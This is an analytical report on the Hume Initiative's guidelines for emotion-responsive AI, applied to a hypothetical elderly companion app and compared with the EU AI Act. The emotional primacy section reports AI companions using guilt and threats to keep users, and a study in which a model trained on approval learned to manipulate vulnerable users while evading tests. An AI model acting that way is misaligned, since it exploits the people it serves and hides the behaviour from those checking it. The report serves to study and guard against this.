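# The Hume Initiative's guidelines for empathic AI: principles, permitted uses and enforcement

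## Who wrote the guidelines and what they cover

The Hume Initiative is a nonprofit that published ethical guidelines in 2022 for software that responds to human emotion, which it calls "empathic AI". The guidelines contain six guiding principles, advice on measuring users' well-being, a list of uses the Initiative accepts under certain conditions, and a list of uses it will never support. A related company, Hume AI, sells voice and expression models and has told its customers to follow the guidelines. Alan Cowen, a psychologist who had led emotion research at Google, founded the company and set up the nonprofit alongside it. The distinction between the two matters when judging a product, because the Initiative wrote the rules while the company holds the contracts with developers.

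### How software responds to emotional cues

The rhythm, stress and intonation of speech, together called prosody, change when a speaker is annoyed, amused or tired. To build a model that detects these changes, a developer collects many recordings, labels each one with what the speaker reported feeling or what emotion listeners heard, and trains the model to predict the labels from the sound. The model then produces a set of scores for each new recording. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, reported in early 2026 that Hume AI's tool scored speech on 48 emotional dimensions.

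Another part of the product then acts on the scores. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen*, an April 2022 interview on the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, Cowen gave the example of a digital assistant that detects frustration in a user's voice and changes its reply. The developer can also treat the frustration as a sign that the last reply was bad, so that the model learns from it.

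The scores describe expressions, and inferring a feeling from an expression is uncertain. Cowen pointed out that anger sounds different on a sports field and on a customer service call, where a model may register it as a little contempt and a little disappointment. VentureBeat's *New startup shows how emotion detecting AI is intrinsically problematic* opened with a 2019 review of research on facial movements that went much further. It concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. That is a good reason for the Initiative to write about "cues of emotion" rather than emotions.

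### The problem the Initiative set out to solve

Companies can count clicks and minutes easily, so engineers often train algorithms to produce more of them. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* starts from this practice. The Initiative concedes that engagement is often a sign of enjoyment. But people also stay on an app out of outrage, envy, insecurity or compulsion, and an algorithm that only counts minutes treats all of these the same as enjoyment.

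On the podcast, Cowen gave the example of a person in a bad mood late at night whose food order has just fallen through. An app with access to that information could infer that the person is easy to provoke. When the person taps an unrelated notification, the app could then show an inflammatory comment thread, because that keeps people in the app. An algorithm can learn that this works without any engineer intending it. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* calls this kind of use making emotion a "lever" for a third-party objective, meaning a goal other than the user's well-being, such as purchases, engagement or habit formation.

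Better emotion recognition makes the lever more effective, which is why the Initiative thinks empathic AI needs its own rules. The Initiative also sees the same technology as the remedy, because a system that can detect frustration can learn to cause less of it. Cowen wanted developers to check that their systems do cause less frustration on average, over time and across many users.

### Founding and publication in 2022

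Cowen founded Hume AI in March 2021, according to Contrary Research. He told the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that he had conceived the company and the nonprofit Initiative together, and that the company started first only because it was the Initiative's sole supporter. At that time he was chief executive of Hume AI and executive director of the Initiative.

The guidelines became public in January 2022. VentureBeat reported their release on the day Hume AI first presented itself to the public, with ten employees and $5 million in funding. Biometric Update's *Lots of skepticism and worry about emotion recognition not a turnoff*, a trade report from that January, dates the VentureBeat article to the same week. VentureBeat had worked from a draft. In April, Cowen spoke of the guidelines as "now launched" on the Initiative's website, and the wording may have changed between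 January and April.

Cowen wanted the guidelines to be more concrete than the usual statements of AI principles. He argued that if a law contained only broad principles, a judge with no knowledge of AI or emotion science would decide which products complied. So the committee went through applications one at a time, and the resulting lists of uses are the distinctive part of the document. Cowen told VentureBeat that the committee's members listed every known use of empathic AI and then voted. The Initiative's website gives a different order, with the six principles first.

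Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that many of the guidelines were "performatively phrased". He said a developer who disliked manipulation would agree with them, and one who didn't care would find a way to justify the product anyway. His objection is stronger against the general principles than against specific rules such as the one on education in VentureBeat's draft, which lets teachers use a model's output for constructive feedback but not for evaluation.

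Cowen was also open about having a commercial reason. The public distrusts software that reads emotion, so a company that never planned to misuse it gains customers by publicly committing not to. Desmond Ong, a member of Cowen's committee who studies emotion and computing at the National University of Singapore, was less hopeful about the market. He had published an ethical framework for the same technology in 2021. In NUS Computing's *An AI that can read your emotions?* (2022), which appeared in the month of the launch, Ong said companies had "no incentive" to adopt such frameworks.

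### The ethics committee

The Hume Initiative credits the guidelines to a committee of eleven. The members' job titles below come from its list, and several are now out of date.

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Emotion and AI research | Alan Cowen, chief executive and chief scientist of Hume AI; Taniya Mishra, chief executive of SureStart and former director of AI research at Affectiva; Desmond Ong, professor at the National University of Singapore; Karthik Dinakar, research scientist at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard Medical School |
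| Psychology | Dacher Keltner, professor at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Law | Kristen Mathews, privacy partner at the law firm Morrison & Foerster; Edward Dove, health law specialist at the University of Edinburgh |
| Design | Danielle Krettek-Cobb, founder of Google's Empathy Lab; Kate McCall-Kiley, head of user insight and design at the US Census Bureau |
| Standards and advisory work | Ben Bland, chair of the IEEE working group on empathic AI; Elizabeth Adams, chief executive of EMA Advisory Services and fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI |

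The committee includes many people who build or study these systems, and two lawyers. None of the listed posts is with a consumer group, a trade union or a civil rights organisation, although such systems read the emotions of workers and consumers, among others. Two members had direct ties to Hume AI. Cowen ran the company, and an earlier company page names Keltner as its chief scientific adviser. *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a 2024 AOL article, remarked on the chief executive's seat on the committee.

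Bland links the guidelines to a more formal effort, a standard on the ethics of emulated empathy that the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, was drafting while he sat on the committee. The IEEE published it in June 2024 as standard 7014-2024, and the working group has since stopped holding official meetings. Ong brought his own framework, under which developers must show that a system works and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and whoever deploys it must keep to the purpose that people agreed to. The Initiative's first principle, beneficence, relies on much the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

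### Which technologies the guidelines cover

The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* defines empathic AI as "any technology that is explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". These cues can come from faces, voices or written words. The phrase "explicitly designed" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret.

On a literal reading, the guidelines don't cover a general chatbot built to answer questions and draft text, even if it offers condolences when a user writes that their father has died. The chatbot has responded to a cue of emotion, but it may not have been designed to. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people tend to respond to sad news with sympathy, so they can learn to do the same without any engineer asking for it.

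The chatbot does fall under the guidelines if its developer intends it to respond to emotion. For example, the developer might instruct it to comfort distressed users, train it on ratings that reward warmer replies to sad messages, or sell it as a companion. A sensible way to settle a doubtful case is to look for that intention in the product's specification, instructions, training data and pre-release tests. This is an interpretation, because the Initiative supplies no test of its own, and a developer who wants to stay outside the guidelines could argue that they don't apply.

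The definition may also exclude the problem that prompted it. The Initiative's leading example of harm is a feed that learned to exploit anger by chasing clicks. Cowen told VentureBeat that search engines, social media algorithms and recommendation systems "are already forms of 'emotion AI'", because emotions influence what people click on. But nobody explicitly designed such a feed to respond to emotion, so the guidelines may not cover it unless the developer knowingly adds emotional cues to its inputs.

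The IEEE set a different scope for its standard, 7014-2024, which AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Ethical Considerations In Emulated Empathy In Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2024) describes as covering systems with "the capacity to identify, quantify, respond to, or simulate affective states". This scope depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers intended, so it includes the condoling chatbot. It also covers a program that reads a script aloud in a grieving voice, since the program simulates emotion. That program is another doubtful case under the Initiative's definition, because the answer depends on whether sadness in a script counts as a cue.

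It is usually clear whether a product built on Hume AI's own models is designed for emotion. The company's Empathic Voice Interface, for example, analyses the tone of a user's speech to shape its spoken reply, so a developer who chooses it for that ability is designing for emotion.

### The four parts and how to use them

The Initiative presents its guidelines in four parts: guiding principles, recommendations for measuring well-being, conditionally supported uses and unsupported uses. A developer with a product in mind can save time by reading the last part first, because the Initiative says it will never support those uses, whatever the safeguards. In the draft that VentureBeat saw, these uses included manipulation and deception.

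If the product isn't ruled out, the next step is to look for it among the conditionally supported uses and note the conditions attached. The Hume Initiative accepts these uses only when the specific application is aligned with the guiding principles and its developer has properly mitigated the risks, so even for a listed use, the developer has to check the actual product against all six principles. The measurement recommendations come last, but they require early planning because a team that has recorded nothing about its users' well-being before launch will struggle to show later that the product improved it.

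Some products will appear on neither list. The Initiative states that the guidelines are not exhaustive and encourages developers of these products to get in touch, so a product is not permitted just because it is missing from the unsupported list.

Cowen expected that some of Hume AI's customers would already comply with the guidelines and that others would have to adjust their products. Those pursuing an unsupported use, such as mass surveillance, could not use the company's platform.

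### Who stands behind the guidelines now

Cowen has left the company. On January 22, 2026, Hume AI (2026) announced that he had joined Google, that Google had taken a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume AI's technology, and that Andrew Ettinger was the new chief executive. The next day, eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), citing *Wired*, reported that Cowen was going to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with several key engineers. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* called the arrangement "a covert takeover with extra steps", but Hume AI continues as an independent company. Ettinger had been chief revenue officer at Appen, which supplies training data. He was still chief executive in September 2026, when a company post listed by Plushcap called him "our CEO".

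Hume AI's business has also shifted towards data and evaluation for voice AI. At the start of 2026, Contrary Research described its three main products as the Empathic Voice Interface, a text-to-speech engine named Octave, and a tool for measuring expression. Developers use them through an API, which lets one program call another. Voice subscriptions ran from a free tier to $500 a month, with custom terms for large customers, and Hume AI claimed more than 100,000 developers and businesses as users. But Ettinger's forecast of over $100 million in revenue for 2026 depended on research partnerships with leading AI laboratories and other companies that want voice data, evaluations and help with training. Hume AI now says that it is building "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI".

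This matters for the guidelines because a growing share of the company's work goes into other firms' general voice models, which are borderline cases under the Initiative's definition. Hume AI's earlier company page said the Initiative's guidelines guided all of its work, but the current page does not mention the Initiative. That alone does not show that Hume AI has dropped the requirement, which is set by its contracts.

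The nonprofit's leadership is less clear. When Hume AI announced Cowen's successor at the company, it did not mention the Initiative. In February 2026, the Initiative's website still listed Cowen on the committee as chief executive of Hume AI. The Initiative has promised from the start that its list of uses would "evolve and grow", but its guidelines page has no revision date, and no revisions to the guidelines or changes to the committee since 2022 have been found.

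## How to test a product against the six principles

Each of the six principles has a one-sentence rule, a few supporting tenets and a corollary that sets out the developer's duty. The table paraphrases each duty and adds a question for an assessor to ask the company. The Hume Initiative supplies no such questions, so these are this report's interpretation.

| Principle | Developer's duty | Question for the assessor |
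|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Strive to understand and improve the ratio of benefits to costs | What shows that people are better off with the product than without it? |
| Emotional primacy | Strive to understand and improve the product's effects on emotion | What does training reward, and could provoking an emotion earn more of it? |
| Scientific legitimacy | Conduct continuing research on capabilities, costs and benefits | Has anyone tested each advertised claim on people like the users? |
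| Inclusivity | Strive to make benefits accessible to all groups, with no extra cost to any | How do accuracy and effects differ between groups? |
| Transparency | Let the people affected observe and study how the system behaves | Could an ordinary user explain what the system infers and why? |
| Consent | Deploy only with continuing informed consent | Whom does the system affect, and has each of them agreed? |

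For beneficence, emotional primacy and inclusivity, developers only have a duty to "strive". An assessor can establish that a company has done no research but can hardly prove that it has not striven, so for these three principles it is better to test the product against the rule itself.

Suppose a company sells a voice companion to people over 65 who live alone, for $15 a month. Its advertisement reads "It knows when you're lonely". The app uses another firm's speech model to score each conversation for loneliness, and the score influences what the companion says and how often it starts a conversation. Every month the company retrains the companion, rewarding the kinds of reply that came before renewals. The company explains all this in plain language at sign-up, asks for consent again every three months and shows subscribers their scores. Subscribers can also let the app record their phone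 calls with family and score both voices, so that the companion can bring up the calls later.

### Beneficence

A company should deploy an empathic technology only if its benefits "substantially outweigh" its costs for individuals and society, though the Initiative gives no figure for "substantially". The Initiative counts increases in well-being as benefits and reductions as costs, so the company's revenue does not count as a benefit.

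The evidence on companions is mixed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work in which talking to a companion eased loneliness. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which, for some groups, companions took time and energy away from relationships with people. A companion could therefore ease a subscriber's loneliness in the short term and still leave them with fewer friends a year later.

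Therefore, no one can judge the companion on beneficence until the company has spent many months comparing subscribers with similar people who don't have the app. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* calls for this kind of experiment before deployment.

### Emotional primacy

Empathic technologies should serve users' emotional well-being and not treat emotion as a means to an end. The Initiative warns that an AI optimising for a third-party objective, such as purchases, "can learn to exploit and manipulate our emotions".

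A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it answers thousands of subscribers' good nights in many different ways. Most replies are plain farewells, but a few say something like "I get lonely when you go". The company records who renews, and retraining makes the replies that preceded renewals more likely. If guilt keeps even a few more people subscribed, the next version of the model will produce more guilt-inducing replies, even if it has no concept of guilt. Some of these will be stronger, and retraining will again favour whichever work best.

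The loneliness score makes the problem worse. Suppose that 80% of subscribers renew after plain farewells. Guilt-inducing farewells raise the rate to 90% among lonely subscribers, who make up a fifth of the total, but irritate everyone else and lower their rate to 70%. If a system can't tell the two groups apart, using guilt lowers overall renewals to 74%, so training removes the tactic. A system with a loneliness score can use guilt only on lonely subscribers and raise overall renewals to 82%. These figures are invented, but they show how an emotional cue can make it profitable to manipulate the people a product is supposed to help.

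*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced this kind of targeting. The researchers trained a language model to earn approval from simulated users, including therapy clients who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Some clients had background details that marked them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these clients approved when the model encouraged them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong. Because a language model also played the users, the experiment shows that training for approval can produce this targeting, but not how common it is in real products.

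Commercial companions produce manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found guilt, a teasing hook or a similar tactic in 37% of the responses. In their experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults about romantic relationships with AI companions, and heard of companions that begged for love and one that threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Neither study establishes why the apps behave this way. A developer may have written the tactic into the instructions, or the model may have learned it in training. The tenet covers both cases, because it applies to a lever "introduced to, or discovered by, the algorithm".

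Making users feel guilty may be bad for a subscription business. De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others. Training a companion to increase renewals might therefore discourage guilt, whereas training it to increase minutes of use would reinforce it. Renewals are a safer target, but they still conflict with the user's interests. The company loses a renewal when a subscriber makes friends and no longer needs the companion, so training could reward a reply that gently discouraged Sunday lunch with the neighbours.

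To address this, the Initiative says that changing how often people laugh or get angry "should be an active choice of developers informed by user well-being metrics". Developers can record, explain and reverse a choice they make themselves, whereas a training process may find something that nobody knows about. For example, the developer might decide to make the companion funnier, then check whether subscribers who received the funnier version were less lonely two months later.

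Well-being must inform the choice, so a developer who deliberately made users feel guilty to sell subscriptions would also break the rule. Even a well-meant target needs checking. If the company rewarded cheerful voices, the companion could learn to change the subject whenever a widow mentioned her husband.

The companion fails this principle because the company trains it on renewals, which are purchases. Charging a subscription does not by itself breach the principle, which concerns what the algorithm optimises for. The company could fix the problem by removing renewals from the training, but an assessor should then ask how it chooses between versions of the app. If staff try two versions and keep whichever brings in more renewals, they are still selecting for purchases, but manually.

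### Scientific legitimacy

Rigorous science should support every claim about a product's capabilities, benefits and drawbacks. The Initiative wants particular scrutiny of claims about capabilities because they are difficult to check. One such claim, "It knows when you're lonely", depends on the disputed question of whether anyone can infer a feeling from an expression.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the review that VentureBeat used against the industry, examines whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make it only then. In one analysis it reports, which pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. Most studies did not report how often people made the same face while feeling something else. Barrett and colleagues accept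 that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but in their view commercial systems detect "facial movements, not emotional expressions".

Two members of the Initiative's committee, Cowen and Keltner, replied in the same journal issue, together with two other psychologists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the issue, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argued that the usual six emotions and the face alone are too narrow a basis. They count more than 20 emotions, which people also express through the voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation.

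Hume AI's *Use case guidelines*, part of its developer documentation, avoid much of the dispute by claiming less. They tell developers to treat the models' outputs as measurements of expressive behaviour, not as direct inferences of what the speaker feels. A label such as "sadness" indicates what people often say an expression means. Hume AI also advises developers to use their own data to work out which signals matter in their setting, to look at the whole pattern of scores instead of the top label, and to test the application in each population that will use it.

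This is a reasonable defence of Hume AI's own claim, but the companion company's claim is harder to prove. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes what a speaker feels from what the speaker tries to convey and from what a listener perceives. The companion's advertisement is about what the subscriber feels. If the supplier sells only measurements of expression, the companion company has to show that those measurements indicate loneliness.

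Voice models struggle even to recognise expressions. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models on 280 recordings of speakers performing the same scripts in different emotions. Guessing among the seven possible answers would give 14.3% accuracy. Hume AI's prosody model scored 38.0%, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 44.3%. Hume AI's model recognised 85% of the neutral recordings and none of the fearful ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hume AI because it reduces each output to a single label. Acted speech may also differ from ordinary conversation.

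Lonely people may also say "I'm fine" in a flat voice. When AOL's reporter scowled and said "I love you" as bitterly as possible, Hume AI's demo gave the sentence the maximum score for love. Peng, Huang and colleagues tested this weakness in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), using 378 synthetic recordings whose tone contradicted the words. The model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 35% on them and 75% on a standard set of acted speech.

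In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*, Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) predicted loneliness from telephone interviews with 310 older adults and compared the predictions with the adults' own reports. Predictions from voice and words together had a correlation of 0.298 with those reports, accounting for about 9% of the variation. Predictions from voice alone had a correlation of 0.195, accounting for about 4%. The researchers mention an earlier study with structured questions that reported 95.6% accuracy at identifying very lonely speakers, but they caution against direct comparison. They suggest using speech alongside existing assessments, not as a diagnosis by itself.

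A high accuracy figure may also come from testing a model on voices from its training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retested seven published model designs on new speakers, and accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. Every new subscriber is also a new speaker to the model, so on this evidence the companion's advertisement fails. The company could probably support a more modest claim, such as that the app tracks changes in how a subscriber sounds.

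### Inclusivity

People in different demographic and cultural groups should benefit from a product "without incurring differential costs". A model trained on one group may not work for another, so the Initiative requires tests in each group the product affects. It also mentions neurodiverse people, whose tone of voice may not fit the patterns a model has learned.

An average can hide large differences between groups. In exploratory comparisons by Khandode and colleagues, the combined model's correlation with reported loneliness was 0.343 for White participants and 0.219 for Black participants. If the companion's model had the same gap, it would be more likely to misjudge the loneliness of Black subscribers, who would pay the same $15 as White subscribers.

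Other studies give reasons to check age and gender. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only five of 92 datasets included people over 65, the companion's entire market. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) reports signs of gender bias in emotion recognisers based on two common speech models, HuBERT and WavLM.

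No one can judge the companion on inclusivity until the company produces results for each group. To produce them, the company will have to ask subscribers for details it would not otherwise need, such as race and first language.

### Transparency

The people affected by a product should know enough to make informed decisions about using it. Those who opt in should be able to see how the company processes their data "and to what ends". The Initiative also wants consent procedures to be "provably understandable", which suggests that plain writing is not enough. The company could test understanding by asking a sample of subscribers, after sign-up, what the app infers from their voices.

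If most of them answer correctly, the companion passes the test for subscribers. The company tells them about the loneliness score, lets them follow it over time and admits that it trains the companion on renewals. The companion still fails under emotional primacy, because disclosing a manipulative objective does not change it.

### Consent

A company should deploy an empathic technology only with the informed consent of "the people whom it affects". The companion app's subscribers give this consent and renew it every three months. But when a subscriber's daughter phones, the app also records and scores her voice without her consent.

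The Initiative does not define "affects", but the word presumably covers more people than the subscriber, since the Initiative could have written "users" instead. The widest reading would include a neighbour the subscriber now visits less often, and no company could get consent from all such people. A workable compromise is to require consent from everyone whose voice the system records or analyses, and to weigh harms to anyone else under beneficence. This fits the Initiative's measurement advice, which is to weigh well-being for users and "other affected parties".

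The blog post *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* reported in 2024 that Hume AI similarly required written informed consent from people who talked to its AI by phone. The daughter has an even stronger claim to be asked, because she may not know that an AI is listening. The companion fails the consent principle unless the app asks her before recording.

The Initiative also accepts the consent of "individuals or communities", but its guidelines do not make clear whether an individual can still refuse if someone consents for the whole community. For example, the manager of a care home might claim to agree on behalf of all its residents, including one who objects.

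### Whether every principle derives from beneficence

A product can satisfy the beneficence principle and still violate the consent principle. Suppose a phone maker secretly installed an AI companion on its customers' phones, and a sound trial showed that they became much less lonely without harm to anyone. The consent principle would forbid the product despite this benefit. That conflicts with the Initiative's statement that every other guiding principle "derives from" beneficence. If it were true, consent would matter only because it protects well-being, and a company could skip it whenever the benefit was certain.

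One defence of the Initiative's consent rule is that companies tend to overrate their own products, so people may do better overall if every company has to ask for consent than if each decides when asking is unnecessary. This defence still justifies the rule by its effect on well-being, but it means enforcing the rule even in the rare case where breaking it would do good. It is a better defence than treating consent as evidence that a product is beneficial. The Initiative considers the people affected "the best judges" of whether a technology serves their well-being, so perhaps nobody can know that a product is beneficial until they agree to it. But the Initiative also lists repeated consent among its least direct measures of well-being, so a sound trial should outweigh it.

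A companion that greatly helped nine in ten subscribers and slightly harmed the rest could pass a test of total benefit, but it would still fail on inclusivity if those it harmed all belonged to the same minority. An assessor should therefore apply the six principles separately and not let a large benefit excuse a failure on another principle.

### Dividing the duties between developer and operator

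The companion company bought its speech model from a supplier. Most of the duties in the principles fall on "developers", which could mean either firm. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) distinguishes the two more clearly. Ong, a member of the Initiative's committee, calls the firm that builds the AI the Developer, the firm that deploys it the Operator, and the person whose emotions it reads the Emoter. The daughter on the recorded call and her mother are both Emoters, and Ong requires consent to any collection of Emoters' data.

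The Developer must show that the AI is scientifically valid, minimise bias, make sure the results hold for new people, and disclose the system's limits. The Operator must set a purpose in advance, check that the outcomes match the intended ones, handle consent and privacy, and train the staff who use the system.

The division is most useful when a product reaches a new population. Suppose the supplier trained its model on working-age adults. The companion company is responsible for using it on people over 65, but cannot easily retrain the model or check that it works for them. The supplier can do both, but has little reason to pay for the work. Ong's solution requires the Operator, here the companion company, to demand proof during contract negotiations that the model works for the new users, and to provide the data for retraining and testing. An assessor should ask the companion company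 for that proof.

Ong's framework and the six principles also catch different faults. Ong's requirement that a system keep to its declared purpose would stop the companion company from later using loneliness scores to decide who gets a discount. The Initiative has no such rule, although a new use of the scores would require fresh disclosure and consent. Ong does not ask what the algorithm optimises for, so a company could declare higher renewals as its purpose and keep to it. Ong would still require the company to show that the benefits to Emoters outweighed the drawbacks, but only the Initiative's principle of emotional primacy rules out the objective itself.

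## Which uses are supported or refused, and what must be measured

A developer who has checked a product against the six principles still has to compare it with the Initiative's two lists, which AOL described in 2024. The list of conditionally supported uses is long and covers several fields. The list of unsupported uses is much shorter and consists of broad categories with a few examples. Because these categories are broad, they can include products that nobody had thought of in 2022, whereas the Initiative supports only the uses it has named.

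### Conditionally supported uses

AOL names arts and culture, communication, education and health among the supported fields. In the April 2022 interview with Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, Cowen also mentioned digital assistants, photo-taking, film and animation. He called the entries "recipes" because each has its own requirements.

The table gives examples that Cowen or the Hume Initiative has described in public, and does not quote the entries themselves. The education condition comes from the draft that VentureBeat saw in January 2022, and the other checks follow from the Initiative's measurement advice or Cowen's remarks. Developers should read the current entries before relying on the table.

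| Field | Examples | Condition or check |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and culture | Animated characters with believable expressions; music that suits the listener | Preserve the variety of emotions people feel, including fear at a horror film |
| Communication | Platforms that help people empathise with each other | Measure whether users become more willing to help others |
| Education | Feedback for teachers | Use the output for constructive feedback, not evaluation |
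| Health | Mental health apps; sorting telehealth patients by need | Use well-validated mental health questionnaires |
| Digital assistants | Replies that change when the user sounds frustrated | Check that users become less frustrated over time |
| Photo-taking | Better pictures on a phone | Keep the data on the phone, as in Cowen's example |

A product in a supported field can still do harm. In VocalAffectBench, Hume AI's model missed fear. If a clinic used vocal scores from a model with that flaw to decide which patients a nurse should call first, a frightened patient might have to wait.

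### Refused uses

The Hume Initiative refuses to support manipulation and deception. AOL cites psychological warfare, deepfakes and "optimising for user engagement" as examples from the Initiative's list of refused uses. The list also includes mass surveillance.

Deepfakes are synthetic recordings or images that imitate real people. The Initiative fears that software that interprets emotion will make them more convincing. For example, a fraudster could generate fifty versions of a grandson's voice asking for money, score each for distress, and send the highest-scoring one. An animator could use the same method to choose the best reading of a line. Since the category is deception, the sensible test is whether the maker intends to fool anyone. On that reading, a film studio could synthesise an actor's voice if the actor agreed and the audience knew.

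Optimising for engagement differs from the other entries on the refused list because it describes what a developer trains an algorithm to do. It can therefore rule out a product in a supported field, such as a mental health app that learns to keep people talking for longer. The refusals are absolute, so this one should override any entry on the supported list. The developer still needs to record how long people use the app, because the Initiative's measurement rules depend on it.

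### Uses on neither list

The guidelines neither approve nor refuse unlisted uses. The Hume Initiative invites developers to get in touch but gives no procedure or deadline for answering them. Until it replies, a developer can only assess the product against the principles and compare it with the most similar listed use. Hume AI's customers may have less freedom, since Cowen told AOL that the company allowed only listed uses.

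### Two hard cases

Suppose an insurer's call centre scores callers' voices for frustration and shows the score to the employee taking the call. Whether the guidelines support this depends mostly on how the insurer uses the score. If the employee slows down and explains the bill again, the score helps the caller. If the software uses the score to find the smallest refund the caller will accept, it exploits the caller's emotion for the insurer's profit. The insurer might also rank employees by how frustrated their callers sound, which would punish whoever happened to get the angriest callers.

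The insurer must also check that the score measures frustration. It could ask a few hundred callers how frustrated they had felt, then use regression, one of the methods Hume AI suggests, to test which combination of vocal scores best predicts their answers. It would also need callers' informed consent. The notice "Calls may be recorded for training purposes" is not enough, because it does not mention that software is assessing their mood. Callers who decline should not lose their place in the queue. With these safeguards, the version that helps employees respond could meet the guidelines.

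A classroom monitor is harder to justify. Suppose a school's camera scores each pupil's face for attention. The Initiative's measurement advice lists interest, boredom and confusion as emotions, so a monitor designed to detect them falls within the Initiative's scope. Telling the teacher that many pupils looked confused during a fractions lesson resembles the constructive feedback that the 2022 draft allowed, but using the scores to calculate a participation mark would be evaluation.

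Even the feedback version has problems. A pupil looking out of the window may be listening, and the scores may be worse for neurodiverse pupils. Pupils who know about the camera may also learn to look attentive. Consent is the largest obstacle, because a pupil can hardly refuse a camera that covers the whole room. The monitor fails the consent principle unless the school can exclude the faces of pupils who refuse.

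### How the EU's rules differ

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on both cases. Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

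The Commission says a call centre may track callers' anger or impatience, for instance to help employees cope with angry customers, but may not track its employees' emotions. A narrow exception allows tracking employees' emotions for personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The insurer should therefore send only the caller's side of the conversation to the model.

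The classroom monitor is illegal in the EU even if the school uses it only for feedback. The Commission bans schools from inferring pupils' interest and attention, and *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also gives attention monitoring as an example. Showing the teacher only a class average would probably not make the monitor legal. The Commission accepts systems that measure the general mood of a crowd, but it considers a system that looks for many angry faces to be inferring the emotions of individuals. A school may still use emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors, if the results cannot affect their grades.

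Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, described a possible loophole to AOL in 2024. If the Act banned only inferring emotions, a manager might discipline an employee for sounding grumpy without claiming that the employee felt grumpy. The European Commission has since closed most of this loophole. In its view, the ban also covers identifying emotions, and a company cannot avoid it by calling anger an "attitude". Describing the scores from Hume AI's models as measurements of expression would therefore probably not make them legal for monitoring staff. Software that counts a newsreader's smiles remains outside the ban, as long as nobody uses the count to infer happiness.

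The ban leaves a larger gap for written text because the Commission limits it to biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A school's tutoring program could therefore infer boredom from what pupils type, but not from how they type it. The Initiative's guidelines cover both. As *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out, Article 5(1)(f) does not itself mention biometric data, so the Court could read the ban more widely. Other parts of the Act may also apply to text-based systems.

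The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission lets employers and schools use emotion recognition to assist people with autism, but not to look for burnout or depression. An employer may measure boredom where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery, but may not use the data to assess performance. Preventing theft does not count as a safety reason. Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so a drowsiness alarm for lorry drivers needs no exception.

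The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, but they did not suspend the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary. They did delay the rules for emotion recognition in other settings, which the Act treats as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, says these rules will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The amendments did not delay the separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

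The Act's ban depends on where a company uses the technology, because employees and pupils are in a weak position to object. The Initiative's refusals depend more on the purpose, so one can permit a use that the other rules out.

| Use | Initiative's guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Helping call centre employees respond to frustrated callers | Acceptable with safeguards and callers' consent | Allowed, but high-risk |
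| Scoring employees' emotions to rate their work | Hard to justify, since employees can't freely refuse | Banned |
| Monitoring pupils' attention for feedback | Possible only if pupils can refuse | Banned |
| Choosing adverts by a shopper's tone of voice to increase sales | Contrary to emotional primacy | High-risk, but allowed unless it amounts to harmful manipulation |

### What developers should measure

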